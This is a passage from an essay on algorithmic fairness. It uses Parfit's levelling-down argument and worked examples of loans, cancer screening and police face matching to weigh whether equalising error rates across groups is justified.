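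Worse predictions for one group can help another when both compete for something scarce. Suppose the loan fund has 100 applicants from each group, and 40% of each group would repay. Credit records divide A's applicants into 50 with a 70% chance of repaying and 50 with a 10% chance. Nothing distinguishes B's applicants from one another. If the fund ignores the records, all 200 applicants look the same, so it chooses 50 by lottery.

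| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Loans repaid by A | Loans repaid by B | Error rate for A | Error rate for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the records | 50 | 0 | 35 | 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Ignore the records | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 45% | 45% |
| Use the records, but reserve half the loans for people without any | 25 | 25 | 17.5 | 10 | 30% | 45% |

Ignoring the records raises both groups' error rates and makes them equal. If we look only at errors, this is all unnecessary harm. But applicants from B get 25 loans instead of none, and ten of them repay. (The other 15 may be worse off, if they end up with a debt they can't pay.)

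This shows that error rates don't always measure a real benefit, but it does not justify making worse predictions. The fund could help B just as much by reserving half the loans for people without credit records, and still choose the best applicants from A. On average, 17.5 borrowers from A would then repay instead of ten. The error rates would no longer be equal, but nobody in B would be worse off as a result.

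*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) makes a related distinction between the loss some people must bear for others to gain when resources are limited and the levelling down that happens when enforcing fairness changes how many people a model selects. A cancer clinic with too few follow-up appointments faces the first kind of loss, and it can move appointments from A to B without using a worse scanner. In the police example, there is no scarce benefit to pass on, and falsely matching a white person does not clear a Black person of suspicion.

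Ignoring information may be more defensible if a regulator can restrict a model's inputs but can't choose its rule. Liang and colleagues discuss university admissions, where test scores predict later grades for every group, but more accurately for some. They prove that banning test scores leaves every regulator worse off if the university may consider group identity and the scores would affect some decisions. If the university may not consider group identity, a ban can be the best option for some regulators who care about the gap in error rates. Even then, the ban is a substitute for a better rule that the regulator can't impose.

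### Trust and standing

A visible gap in error rates can itself do harm. Parfit lists several possible effects of inequality, including envy, conflict, damage to self-respect and giving some people power over others. If equalising error rates prevents such effects, someone gains, but this benefit makes equality valuable only as a means. Parfit also imagines a world in which two groups do not know of each other's existence. Inequality between them cannot cause resentment or put one group in the other's power, so anyone who still objects to it must think it bad in itself.

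Trust matters in cancer screening because people who distrust a clinic may stay away. Suppose that 800 people in A and 200 in B have cancer, and that 80% of the first group and 60% of the second attend. The screen finds

- in A: 800 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 576 cancers
- in B: 200 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 84 cancers

With the older scanner, the clinic would find 448 of the cancers in A. It would find at most 140 in B, even if equal treatment persuaded everyone there to attend. Compared with the better scanner, that is 128 fewer in A and at most 56 more in B. The clinic could instead keep the better scanner and try to raise attendance in B, for instance by offering appointments closer to where people live.

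The argument is stronger for loans. People who expect a lender to misjudge them may never apply, and so never build up the credit records that would let lenders judge them better. A lender that equalised its error rates might break this cycle, but only if applicants noticed and believed that their own chances had improved.

Standing matters most in policing. When the state wrongly suspects members of one group more often, it may treat them as less than full citizens. It may also lose their cooperation, and police depend on the public for information. Yet equalizing error rates by lowering the match threshold for white people would leave Black people just as likely to be falsely matched. Some people might still accept a shared burden more readily than an unequal one. Voters who had ignored false matches might also demand better software once they were at risk themselves, which is the incentive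 argument applied to politics.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell warn that levelling down can also cause stigma and a loss of solidarity, and can amount to unequal concern for the people affected. Patients in A who learned that they had been given a worse scanner for B's sake might well resent B, even though B had gained nothing.

### When necessary harm is also in dispute

Harm that helps a worse-off group is easier to defend, but not everyone accepts it. Parfit's two examples about eyesight correspond to the two parts of the accuracy loss. Blinding the sighted resembles unnecessary harm because it helps nobody. In his other example, a genetic change causes all children to be born as twins, one of them blind, and doctors transplant one eye from the sighted twin to give the blind twin sight. Parfit was inclined to think this policy justified, though he recognised that some people believe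 in a right to keep the organs one is born with.

The duty not to harm patients raises a similar problem in medicine. The minimax rule in the worked example lowers B's error rate from 36% to 24% but raises A's from 8% to 20%. Martinez and colleagues invoked the principle of avoiding harm to rule out unnecessary harm, but their condition permits this change. A doctor who owes the duty to each patient separately may object to it, since it would be wrong to misdiagnose one patient in order to diagnose another correctly.

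One reply is that a clinic with a single rule for everyone has to favour somebody. If it has not used a model before, choosing the minimax rule takes nothing away from patients in A, who had no claim to the rule that suits them best. If it has used the most accurate rule for years, switching looks more like harming them. But if a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, the minimax rule benefits A as well.

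Even someone who gives priority to the worse-off has to decide how much. Parfit begins his lecture with an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to a city where their disabled child would get special treatment or to a suburb where their healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, but not if the healthy child would lose too much. Parfit says that the Priority View does not determine how much extra weight the worse-off should get either, and that people have to use their judgement. In the worked example, they would have to judge whether to accept four more mistakes about A for each one avoided about B.

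The duty not to harm is less of an obstacle outside medicine. A fund that moves a loan from one applicant to another takes nothing the first applicant already had. When the police raise the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, much of the harm falls on victims of crime, whom the police also have a duty to protect, so a duty not to harm does not clearly favour either threshold.
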